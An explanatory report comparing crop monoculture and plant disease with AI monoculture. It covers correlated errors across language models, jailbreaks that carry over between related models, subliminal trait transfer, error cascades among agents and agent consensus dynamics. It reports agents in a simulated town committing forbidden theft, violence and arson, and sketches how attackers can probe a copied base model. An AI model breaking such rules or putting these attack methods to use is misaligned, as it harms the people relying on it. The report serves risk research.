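An earlier analysis of 11 studies of wheat rust, which Gibson and Nguyen cite, found that mixtures had 28 percent less disease than single varieties on average, though some had more. Across many crops, mixtures yield about 2 to 4 percent more than single varieties on average, with a larger advantage where disease is common. A farmer who judges mixtures by a year with little disease may reasonably think they are hardly worth the trouble.

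### Common hosts favor the pathogens that can attack them

Planting one variety widely also changes the pathogen. A mutant spore that can attack a variety will probably land on something else and die out if that variety is rare, but it can multiply across a whole region if everyone grows it. The National Research Council adds that dense planting helps the new race spread, and that the problem is worse in the tropics, where no winter interrupts the pathogen's reproduction.

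In Leonard's greenhouse work, race T had a 43 percent advantage over race O on T-cytoplasm corn and a 12 percent disadvantage on normal corn. As a rough estimate, if spores land at random, race T gains on race O only when T-cytoplasm plants make up more than about 22 percent of the crop.

The speed of the takeover changes even more. If race T starts as one spore in a million and 85 percent of the corn has T-cytoplasm, it would make up half of the fungus after about 46 generations, or a few summers at ten days per generation. With 25 percent of the corn in T-cytoplasm, it would need about 800 generations, or roughly half a century of summers. These estimates ignore winter losses and much else. If race T had no disadvantage on normal corn, which Leonard's results don't rule out, it would have become more common at any share of T-cytoplasm, though still more slowly when the share was low.

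Resistance that depends on one gene is especially easy for a pathogen to overcome. Many such genes let the plant detect a particular molecule that the pathogen produces. The pathogen escapes detection if it loses or alters that molecule, which may take only a single mutation.

How long a resistance gene lasts also depends on the pathogen or pest. According to the National Research Council, single genes fail soonest against wind-borne pathogens, such as powdery mildews, and fast-breeding insects. They may last much longer against a pathogen that hardly moves. Resistance from many genes, each with a small effect, is usually durable too, because no single change in the pathogen defeats it.

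Breeders can also combine several strong resistance genes in one variety, which they call pyramiding. If one spore in a million can get past one gene and one in a million can get past another, only one in a million million can get past both. This advantage disappears if farmers also grow varieties that have just one of the genes, because the pathogen can then adapt to the genes one at a time. Combinations of genes against stem rust have held up well in American wheat. As of 1993, the United States had not had a widespread stem rust epidemic since the late 1950s, although some of the same genes had failed when breeders used them on their own.

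A mixture could in principle cause a similar problem by favoring a "complex" race of the pathogen that can attack every variety in it. Against such a race, the mixture is no better than a uniform crop. Complex races have not taken over quickly in limited field observations, but Mundt considers the question open. Many of the reassuring models rely on the assumption that a pathogen becomes less fit with each extra variety it can attack, for example by reproducing more slowly, and he doubts that this is consistently true on farms. Because of the risk, the Yunnan team screened 208 rice varieties for new combinations.

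### Wild populations and the American chestnut

Diversity protects wild species less reliably than it protects crops. In experiments on hosts other than crops, many of them insects or water fleas, Gibson and Nguyen found that diverse populations had about 18 percent less disease than less diverse ones. Diversity may protect crops more reliably partly because crop researchers know beforehand which varieties are resistant and choose their mixtures accordingly.

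In 22 studies that surveyed natural populations, more diverse populations sometimes had less disease and sometimes had more. The exception was threatened species, in which less diverse populations tended to have more disease. Diversity may still have protected the other species. If a parasite mostly attacks the most common type of host, the rarer types do better and become more common, so heavy disease can make a population more diverse. Surveys can't easily distinguish this from the effect of diversity on disease.

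The frost calculation suggests that diversity should also make losses more predictable. Paplauskas (2026), in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model for the Effect*, tested this with 211 comparisons from studies of animals and bacteria. Diverse host populations had less disease on average, but the amount of disease varied no less from one population to another. This result doesn't contradict the calculation, because his measure expresses variation relative to the average and would not change if diversity halved both the average and the spread around it.

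He also found that the reduction in average disease was statistically clear only for parasites that infect a single host species. Genetic differences within one species may not much hinder a parasite that can already live in several.

The threshold model also explains why blight virtually destroyed the American chestnut even though the trees were genetically varied. Nearly every tree was susceptible to the fungus, so p was close to 1.

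Like the Irish potato epidemic, chestnut blight began when a pathogen reached a new region. The National Research Council gives Dutch elm disease and white pine blister rust in North America as further examples. A population that has never been exposed to a pathogen has not had the chance to evolve resistance to it, so any resistance it has is there by luck. Mundt uses "functional diversity" for differences that affect a disease. Finding them requires knowledge of the host and the pathogen, as well as field tests, and when a pathogen has just arrived there may not be time to gain that knowledge or run the tests.

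## Do AI agents built on one model share weaknesses as uniform crops do?

In experiments, agents built on one base model often fail on the same inputs, and giving them different prompts usually reduces this only partly. Agents built on different companies' models share fewer errors, but still more than they would by chance. Researchers disagree about how much of that excess comes from similarity between the models, because some questions are hard for every model.

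The closest crop parallel is American corn in 1970, when the hybrids varied but nearly all had T-cytoplasm. Agents with different further training resemble those hybrids, while agents that differ only in their prompts and tools are more like one clone growing in different soils.

### Copies with different prompts

Researchers often measure shared errors by giving two agents the same questions and correlating which ones each gets wrong. A correlation of 1 means the agents err on exactly the same questions, while 0 means they err together only as often as their separate error rates would predict.

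*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested four small language models from different developers on questions about common misconceptions. Each question offered a true answer and a false one. Errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between two runs of the same model and 0.40 between two different models.

They then estimated how many independent agents a group is worth. Averaging many independent judgments cancels out most of their errors, but it can't cancel an error that all the agents make. If every pair in a group of N agents has an error correlation of ρ, the group is worth this many independent agents:

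N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.68, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and a thousand to about 1.5, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation. With a correlation of 0.40, ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2. Begin and colleagues also had ten copies of one model bet on answers in a simulated market. The market's answer was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than the 70.2 percent for a single copy working alone.

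Prompting the ten copies to play different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, made them somewhat more independent. Their error correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44, almost as low as the figure for different models. The effect was much smaller in *Social Chain of Thought* (2026), where different personas lowered the correlation only from 0.69 to 0.65. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a "skeptic" and an "advocate" built on one model had an error correlation of 0.98 on one set of fact-checking tasks and 0.29 on another. A company therefore can't assume that giving its agents different roles will make them independent, and would have to test them on its own tasks.

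These experiments changed the agents' instructions but not their tools. A tool can remove a particular weakness, as when an agent uses a calculator instead of relying on the model's arithmetic. But the model still decides when to use the calculator and what to enter, so it can still get the problem wrong.

### Random variation is not diversity

Two copies of a model have the same chance of getting a question wrong, even when their answers differ. The answers can differ because the software picks words partly at random, which can look like a difference of opinion.

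Suppose a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong 90 percent of the time, and a company takes a majority vote among nine copies. At least one copy will answer correctly in about six votes out of ten, so the group will look varied, but the majority will be wrong 99.9 percent of the time. If the model gets a question wrong only 10 percent of the time, the majority will be right 99.9 percent of the time. Voting among copies removes nearly all of the model's occasional mistakes but makes its usual mistakes almost certain. A second model would help if it usually answered correctly where the first one fails.

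Developers can make a model's answers more random by raising a setting called temperature. When Begin and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1.0, the error correlation between copies fell from 0.85 to 0.54 with little change in accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, partly because each copy made extra mistakes of its own, and accuracy dropped to 62 percent, from 71 percent at the lowest setting.

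Some T-cytoplasm plants probably escaped the blight in 1970 because few spores happened to land on them, but their seeds would have been as susceptible as any others.

### Different further training

Further training could remove a base model's weaknesses, but they often remain. Attacks such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, tend to carry over from a base model to models trained from it, according to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026). In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), models with the same base had almost the same weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.98, compared with about 0.81 for models whose bases were trained separately with the same recipe. The models with a common base had also received similar further training, so agents with very different further training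 would probably have less similar weaknesses.

Some further training makes copies of a model err together more often. Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tulu 3, an openly available family of models, before and after preference optimization. This stage trains a model to give the kind of answer that people or other models have rated more highly. The error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. The training may have created new blind spots, or it may only have made the model's answers less random, which would also raise the correlation.

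### Models from different companies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examSamined more than 350 language models. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

Researchers compared 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford University. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so models that chose among them at random would have agreed 33 percent of the time. The researchers also compared 349 models on a leaderboard from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Most of those questions had ten possible answers, and when both models were wrong, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

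Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. A shared architecture, or basic network design, added about 8 points on Hugging Face. Kim and colleagues couldn't test this on Helm because many companies with models there keep their designs private.

On Helm, accuracy mattered more to how often two models agreed than whether the same company made them. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed an estimated 13 points more often than two average models did, compared with about 5 points on Hugging Face. As models improve, those from different companies may therefore become more alike in the mistakes they still make.

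Models with different names are sometimes very similar. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

Later studies have found similar patterns, with exceptions. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two strong models from different companies made more similar errors than two weak models from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting the companies or model families in a system may overstate its diversity. But *The Interaction Tax* (2026) found that the results of Claude, GPT and Gemini models were correlated on a route-planning task, nearly uncorrelated on another task,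 and negatively correlated on a molecule-design task. Combining those models could therefore help a good deal on some tasks and much less on others.

### An old experiment repeated with coding agents

Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, then use the result that most of the versions produce. This protects against errors only if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do, with 27 programmers from two universities. The programmers' versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

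Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, then ran the 48 that passed an entry test on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

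Most of the faulty programs got the same two parts of the specification wrong. The programs had to find the smallest circle that contains three given points, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much too large when the points form a long, flat triangle. Agents from several companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages, but none of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex failed on any input.

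Voting still helped, although it can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs make. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a voting group of three failed on 131. These averages somewhat overstate the benefit of voting, because one very bad program caused more than half of all the failures and two sound programs could easily outvote it.

### Hard questions can make unrelated models look alike

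The students in 1986 worked independently, but their programs also failed on the same inputs. Some problems are hard for almost everyone, which makes it difficult to measure how many shared errors come from a shared model.

Suppose two unrelated models answer 100 questions. Each model has a 10 percent chance of missing an easy question and a 90 percent chance of missing a hard one. On any given question, one model's mistake doesn't change the other's chance of making one.

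| | Number of questions | Questions that both models get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Hard | 50 | 50 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 40.5 |
| Total | 100 | 41 |

Each model gets half of the 100 questions wrong. An analyst who ignored difficulty would expect both models to get the same 25 questions wrong, but would find 41. The error correlation is 0.64, close to what Begin and colleagues measured between copies of the same model, even though these two models have nothing in common.

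Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by counting only questions that both models got wrong. But some wrong answers are more tempting than others; people who don't know the capital of Australia, for example, usually say Sydney. If one wrong answer attracts three-quarters of the mistakes and two others share the rest equally, even two unrelated models will pick the same wrong answer 59 percent of the time, which is about the rate on Helm.

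Jo, Garg and Raghavan's *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reanalyzed data from both leaderboards with a statistical method that exam designers use. The method estimates how difficult each question is and, in their version, how tempting each wrong answer is. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg worked on both studies, so he is partly questioning his own earlier result.

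The correction can also hide real similarity, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, a question that exposes it just looks hard, so monoculture is hardest to detect when all the models share the same weaknesses. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them fell to the level of noise, but it reappeared as they added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

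The researchers couldn't tell whether the models on HELM were a monoculture. On Hugging Face, they found two clusters of models, which matched the models' developers and families better than their strengths in particular subjects. They concluded that some of the similarity among the Hugging Face models was real.

If every corn variety in a county failed during a severe drought, that would not show that they shared a susceptible gene. To separate inherited susceptibility from growing conditions, the Wisconsin researchers who studied yellow leaf blight planted pairs of lines that differed only in their cytoplasm. The nearest equivalent with AI is to give related and unrelated models the same questions. Begin and colleagues did this and found correlations of 0.68 for related models and 0.40 for unrelated ones. Hard questions raise both correlations, so they don't easily explain the difference.

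The 0.40 between different models is more doubtful, since difficulty could account for much of it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reported correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini across 568 questions. That result is also doubtful, because all sensible forecasters err in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) compares models with people in games. When there was no reward for agreeing or disagreeing, models made more similar choices than people did. When the game rewarded players for choosing differently, people did much better than the models. Difficulty is less likely to explain these results because the games don't test knowledge of a right answer.

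If all of a company's agents fail on the same input, the cause matters for prevention, though it doesn't change the immediate damage. Adding a different model can help if the base model has a flaw, but not if the problem is too hard for every available model.

### How concentrated is the use of agents?

Crop scientists measure concentration by the area planted with each variety. There seems to be no public count of agents by base model, so the available figures are indirect.

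*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covered 30 leading agents available at the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and the exceptions included agents from Chinese developers that ran their own models. Nine of the 30 let customers choose among models from different companies. The number of products was therefore a poor guide to the number of underlying models.

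Newer figures vary widely depending on what they count. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reports estimates from Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns a stake in Anthropic. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* uses payments by American businesses that use Ramp's financial software. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts code contributions marked as an agent's on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models, publishes data on its own traffic.

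| What the figure counts | Shares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Business spending on access to models for use in software, 2026 | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | Rojas |
| US businesses that pay each company, August 2026 | Anthropic 43.8%, OpenAI 39.8% | Ramp |
| Marked contributions to public code, August 2026 | Claude Code 77%, top three agents 91% | Amplifying |
| Requests through OpenRouter, week of October 19, 2026 | DeepSeek 26.5%, OpenAI 18.5%, Z.ai 10.7%, Anthropic 5.5% | OpenRouter |

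Spending figures give more weight to expensive models, and many of the most used models on OpenRouter are cheap or free. That probably explains part of the difference between Anthropic's 55 percent share of spending and its 5.5 percent share of requests. OpenRouter also attracts customers who want to switch between models.

The GitHub figure probably overstates Claude Code's lead, because it misses agents that leave no mark and counts different units for different agents. Bogdanov's *AI Coding Agents* cites a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by the software company JetBrains. Claude Code led, with 39 percent of developers using it, while 16 percent used Codex.

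Each company also sells several models, so a company's share is not the same as a base model's share. On model-sharing platforms, developers can state which base model they started from, but they don't have to, and nobody verifies their answers.

No single base model in these figures has a share close to that of corn with T-cytoplasm, which made up about 85 percent of the American crop in 1970. Within one organization, though, one model's share can easily be 100 percent.

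### The Gradient Institute's "monoculture collapse"

In July 2025, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, considered the case of a single organization that controls all its agents and may use several of them to check the same work. If the agents share a base model, one unusual case or hostile prompt can make all of them fail at once. Their agreement then looks like confirmation, so the organization may be more confident than if it had used one agent.

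Their example is a hypothetical bank's fraud detection system with five agents, all fine-tuned from the same base model. Criminals devise a scheme with wording that the base model consistently misjudges. All five agents miss it, and the system reports high confidence that the transactions are legitimate. The losses continue until human auditors notice the pattern. Each agent makes the mistake separately, without being persuaded by the others.

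Reid and colleagues made up this example and took no measurements of their own to support their case for monoculture collapse. They explained why agents with the same base model should fail together, and noted that even different base models often have similar designs, training data and training methods. They also cited an earlier study in which debates among similar models settled on the majority view.

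Gradient Institute's later article, *Scaling Sameness*, says the collapse was "largely a theoretical concern" at the time of the report but that evidence has started to confirm it. Its main evidence is the 60 percent agreement that Kim and colleagues found. The article doesn't mention that 33 percent would be expected by chance, and the study tested models separately rather than agents working together. The simulated market of Begin and colleagues is a closer test because its agents formed a group, but it used small models and quiz questions. No published study appears to have measured how often all the agents in a real business fail at once.

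The article recommends treating unanimous agreement on ambiguous or unfamiliar cases as a possible warning sign. This could help when someone recognizes a case as unusual. In the invented fraud case, however, the transactions looked ordinary to every agent, so the bank would have had no particular reason to question their agreement.

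## Can a failure spread between AI agents as a disease spreads between plants?

In experiments, AI agents have picked up wrong answers, opinions and naming habits from one another, mostly through ordinary text. The receiver usually doesn't need to have the same base model as the sender. The main exception is subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through training data that seems unrelated to it. This usually works much better when the two models share a base, which makes it the closest parallel to a pathogen race that attacks only some crop varieties.

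### What could carry a failure

| Carrier | What it passes on | Does the receiver need the same base model? |
|---|---|---|
| Message | A mistake, an opinion or an instruction | No |
| Shared file | The same, for as long as the file exists | No |
| Memory (notes an agent keeps) | The same, to the agent's own later sessions | No |
| Training data written by a model | What the text states, and sometimes traits it never mentions | For unmentioned traits, largely yes |

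A message affects an agent only while it remains in the agent's context. Files and notes last longer, so an agent may read a mistake months after another agent made it, much as banana roots can encounter a fungus that has been in the soil for years. Some text also instructs its reader to pass it on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that the spread of such text depended heavily on the model and that a short warning nearly stopped it, so the paper called the risk "real but currently limited".

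Training data can change the model's weights, so every agent that a company later builds from the model starts out with the change. This is more like a farmer planting an infected potato tuber than like a spore spreading on the wind.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues first reported subliminal learning in 2025. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard experiment:

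1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of random-looking numbers, and they discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. They train a "student", which starts from the same base model, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favorite animal.

The student often names the owl. One likely reason is that a model uses the same weights to write about animals and to pick numbers, so an instruction about owls slightly shifts which numbers it picks. Training then adjusts the student's weights to reproduce that shift. If the student started from the same weights as the teacher, this can make it favor owls too. Cloud and colleagues supported this explanation with a mathematical argument. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026)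 summarizes the argument as showing that, under certain conditions, training on the teacher's output moves a student with the same starting weights in the teacher's direction.

Tang and colleagues also tested which feature of the numbers transmits the preference. They replaced the numbers in the lists with numbers drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each one. Students trained on these lists still showed 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in Pythia, a family of small research models, and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo, another family. Part of the signal is therefore how often the teacher uses each number.

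For comparison, the team trained control students on numbers from a model with no added preference. They also gave students arithmetic and general-knowledge prompts, to check that training hadn't just made the animal's name more likely everywhere. They then varied what the teacher and student had in common. A model's starting weights are the random numbers it has before any training. The results for Pythia models of one size were:

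| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student's preference beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The 19 percent in the last row is well above the about 2 percent expected by chance, so a shared base isn't strictly necessary. One run reached 61 points, but the typical gain was tiny.

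Tests between larger models from different developers have mostly found no transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer in both directions between OLMo and Qwen models. After training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favored cats, a Qwen student named cats 1.2 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent before. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a student could learn to count letters from a teacher's answers to unrelated requests when both were the same model. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for its control. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training raised its score to 80.9 percent.

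One exception is "phantom transfer", in which the teacher writes ordinary answers instead of numbers, and researchers remove any that mention the preference. Students from other model families can still acquire it. Follow-up work that Feng and colleagues review found faint traces of the preference in the text, which people and other models could often spot. The meaning of the text, which any model can read, probably carries the preference in this case.

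The other exception is when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, a common way to train a small model from a larger one. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models with this method. The probabilities include those for animal names, even if no animal appears in the text. The team also tested a version that uses only the most likely words. When they left the animal names out of that version, almost nothing passed from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

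Researchers also disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it occurred with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computation by training only a small add-on to the student's weights, but disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the student's standing instructions. One student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers under the instructions used in training, but in only 13 percent with no instructions.

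Feng and colleagues argue that the effect also occurs without LoRA. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers, a student with the smallest LoRA add-on named cats 87 percent of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so 3 percent of the time. But training all the weights also passed on the preference when they supplied far more data, so large training runs may be more exposed than the small experiments suggest.

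### How far the comparison with a pathogen race goes

Race T's toxin worked only on T-cytoplasm corn. Similarly, training on numbers generated by a model that loves cats strongly shifts a second model toward cats if both have the same base model, but usually has little or no effect otherwise. A company is therefore most exposed when it trains a new model on text from agents that share its base model, and searching that text for suspicious content wouldn't necessarily help.

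Subliminal learning differs from a plant disease in how it reproduces. A fungus makes new spores in the plant it has infected without anyone's help, but a student model that has come to prefer owls passes on the preference only if someone uses it to write training data and trains another model on that data. Subliminal learning has no R0 of its own, because developers decide how many other models each model "infects".

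The copying is also less faithful. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes developed a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's. A model can also be good at passing on a preference but poor at acquiring one. In the experiments with next-word probabilities, the smallest Pythia model that Tang and colleagues tested passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion weights, but acquired little from any of them.

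### Errors that pass between working agents

Agents that work together can pass on mistakes without any training. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes this with the kind of equation that epidemiologists use. In a simple case, each agent exchanges messages with k others. Let β be the chance that a mistaken agent's message makes the receiver mistaken too, and δ the chance that a mistaken agent drops the error in a given round. While few agents are mistaken, their number is multiplied each round by about:

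1 − δ + kβ

The error spreads if kβ is greater than δ, so the ratio kβ/δ is the equivalent of R0. For example, if β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3, the number of mistaken agents grows by 20 percent a round when each agent has five contacts, and shrinks by 10 percent when each has two. In the study's experiments, errors quickly reached nearly all the agents when the network was densely connected or ran through a central hub, and spread more slowly when communication was decentralized.

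Uniformity could affect both β and δ. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists a shared model among the conditions that favor such cascades, because agents with the same blind spots are less able to correct an error they receive. This is plausible, since Begin and colleagues found that copies of one model tend to make the same errors. But their agents answered separately, so the results don't show how often one agent would correct another's mistake.

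### Opinions and conventions

Uniform groups of agents seem to reach agreement more easily than mixed ones. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that uniform groups converged faster and more predictably. It also found that in mixed groups, some agents had much more influence than others.

Which model the agents share also matters. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Discussion reduced disagreement in every group, but by very different amounts. The six models ranked similarly on a different topic, a four-day work week, so the differences probably come from the models rather than the topic.

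Conventions can also spread with no leader. In the "naming game" of *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), agents meet in pairs and try to choose the same word, remembering earlier rounds, and the population settles on a shared word. A critic objected that the models might just be reproducing what they had read about such games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that populations favored certain words even when individual agents had no preference, and that small groups of agents that never changed their word could overturn an established convention.

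*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) ran a similar game with 24 agents at a time, all running the same model. Llama populations nearly always settled on the same one of two words, while GPT populations showed only a mild group bias. Some populations settled on the word their agents had initially disfavored. A company that tests one agent therefore can't be sure which convention many copies of it will settle on.

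### The 1,000 agents that agreed

In August 2026 the news site ScienceAlert reported that a large group of AI agents with no leader, reward or right answer could all end up making the same choice (Öz, 2026, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*). The story is based on a paper in *Science Advances*, which AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* cites as *AI agents can coordinate via majority following beyond human scale*.

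An earlier version, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, sets out the method. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless options, such as the letters k and z. The researchers pick an agent at random, show it everyone else's current choice and ask it to choose again. It has no memory of earlier rounds. If m is the share of agents choosing the first option minus the share choosing the second, the chance that the agent picks the first is close to:

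P = ½ × [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh is a standard S-shaped function, and β (unrelated to the β in the error model) measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose 60 percent of the group favors k, so m is 0.2. An agent picks k about 60 percent of the time if β is 1, so the majority stays about the same size. If β is 3.75, the agent picks k 82 percent of the time and the majority grows quickly. Full agreement requires a β of roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 3.5 for 1,000 agents.

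For most models, β, which measures how strongly agents follow the majority, fell as groups grew. This limited the groups that could agree to about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. In the earlier version of the paper, the time GPT-4 Turbo took to agree at 1,000 agents came from a single run. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the team measured β at that size and inferred that the group would agree. The headline claim is fair, but there is less evidence for it than readers might assume.

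*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeated the measurement and attributed the limit to perception. The models it tested always recognized a strong majority but had more trouble detecting a slight one in a long list. De Marzo and colleagues had found that models' simple counting did not get much worse as lists grew, so the explanation isn't settled.

A blight can start from a single spore, but this kind of agreement is unlikely to spread from a single agent. In a group of 1,000 with β at 3.75, an agent that sees one dissenter among the other 999 would join the dissenter only about once in 1,800 choices. Following the majority therefore tends to eliminate one agent's error, but it entrenches an error that most of the agents already make. Such a widespread error is more likely when the agents share a weakness. The experiment doesn't show whether mixing models would help, because all the agents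 in each group ran on the same model.

### A simulated town with mixed models

The most direct comparison of uniform and mixed populations comes from the company Emergence AI. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, put ten agents in each of five copies of a simulated town for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the software let agents commit them. The crime counts come from Emergence AI's project summary, *EMERGENCE WORLD*.

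| Town | Crimes | Agents left after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 (in about 4 days) | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |

The mixed town avoided the worst outcomes but did much worse than the best single-model town. The Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town but committed some in the mixed one. Unlike a resistant plant, which normally stays resistant when its neighbors are sick, these agents changed their behavior when their neighbors changed.

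That doesn't prove that crime was contagious, because the Claude agents may have been responding to theft or scarcity rather than imitating anyone. The figures also come from one representative run per town, although the company reports that other runs went broadly the same way.

### Distance, seasons and speed

Ten generations of corn blight took about 100 days in 1970. If AI agents exchange a message every minute, ten rounds take ten minutes, however far apart the agents are, and winter doesn't interrupt them as it does the blight.

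Distance between fields slows the spread of a fungus, but the spread of a failure between AI agents depends on which agents can exchange messages or open the same files. Traits can also spread through training data, but much more slowly, because they pass on only when a developer trains another model.

### Blind selection and deliberate attack

A fungus adapts to a crop variety only through chance mutations, so a rare variety is relatively safe. A human attacker can choose a rare AI agent because it is valuable, so rarity protects an agent only as long as attackers consider it not worth the effort. An attacker who can obtain or rent the agent's base model can test attacks on a copy until one works, and the agent's owner sees none of the failed attempts. A widely used model is still the more attractive target, since the same attack can be reused against many agents.

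Planning also weakens combined defenses. A spore has to get past two resistance genes at once, but an attacker may be able to test two defenses separately. If one attempt in a million gets past each defense, the attacker might need about two million attempts instead of a trillion. The advantage is smaller if the attacker can't tell which defense stopped an attempt, or if getting past one makes the other harder to get past.

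### Would a mixture of models slow the spread?

In the crop example with an R0 of 4, planting four varieties in equal parts stopped each race, because each could infect only a quarter of the plants. Suppose a harmful message always affects agents on one base model when they read it, and affects agents on three other models half the time. In an equal mixture of the four, the average chance of an agent being affected is 62.5 percent. A message with an R0 of 4 in a group using only the first model would therefore have an R0 of 2.5 in the mixture and would still spread.

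Some failures probably carry over from one developer's models to another's, because developers train their models on similar text and to follow instructions in plain language. In the jailbreak experiments, models had very similar weaknesses even when their bases were trained separately with the same recipe. Models from different companies may differ more, but a false statement in a shared file can spread without a technical weakness, because any agent that trusts the file may repeat it.

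A mixture of models should therefore protect best against failures that depend on the details of one model's weights, such as a trait hidden in lists of numbers. It will probably protect less against a persuasive message than a mixture of rice or barley varieties does against a fungus, unless one of the models is good at recognizing what is wrong with the message.

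## Can uniformity do harm without a disease or an attack?

Uniformity can do harm without a disease or an attack when individuals make decisions that affect one another. If several firms rank job applicants with the same algorithm, or many AI agents respond to a traffic tip in the same way, the group can do worse than a more varied one even though nothing has malfunctioned. Measured losses range from less than 1 percent in some models of hiring to about 50 percent longer trips in a traffic experiment.

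The crop disasters don't illustrate this kind of harm, because uniformity reduced harvests only after a disease, a frost or a drought arrived. Plants compete for light and water, but they don't make decisions, so they can't interfere with each other by making the same one. People can, as when two employers want the same candidate and one hires her first, or when drivers pick the same road and add to its traffic.

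### Two firms and one ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan consider two firms that each want to hire one person from the same list of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that a vendor sells to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the evaluators make independent errors. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate on its ranking.

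Suppose there are three candidates. Ana would be worth 1 to either firm. Ben and Carl would be worth practically nothing, though Ben is very slightly better. The correct ranking is therefore Ana, Ben, Carl. In the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors, a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it has in the wrong order. Say that each wrong pair multiplies the probability by 0.5 for a private evaluator and by 0.45 for the algorithm. Then:

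| Where the ranking puts Ana | Private evaluator | Shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 57.1% | 60.5% |
| Second | 28.6% | 27.2% |
| Third | 14.3% | 12.3% |

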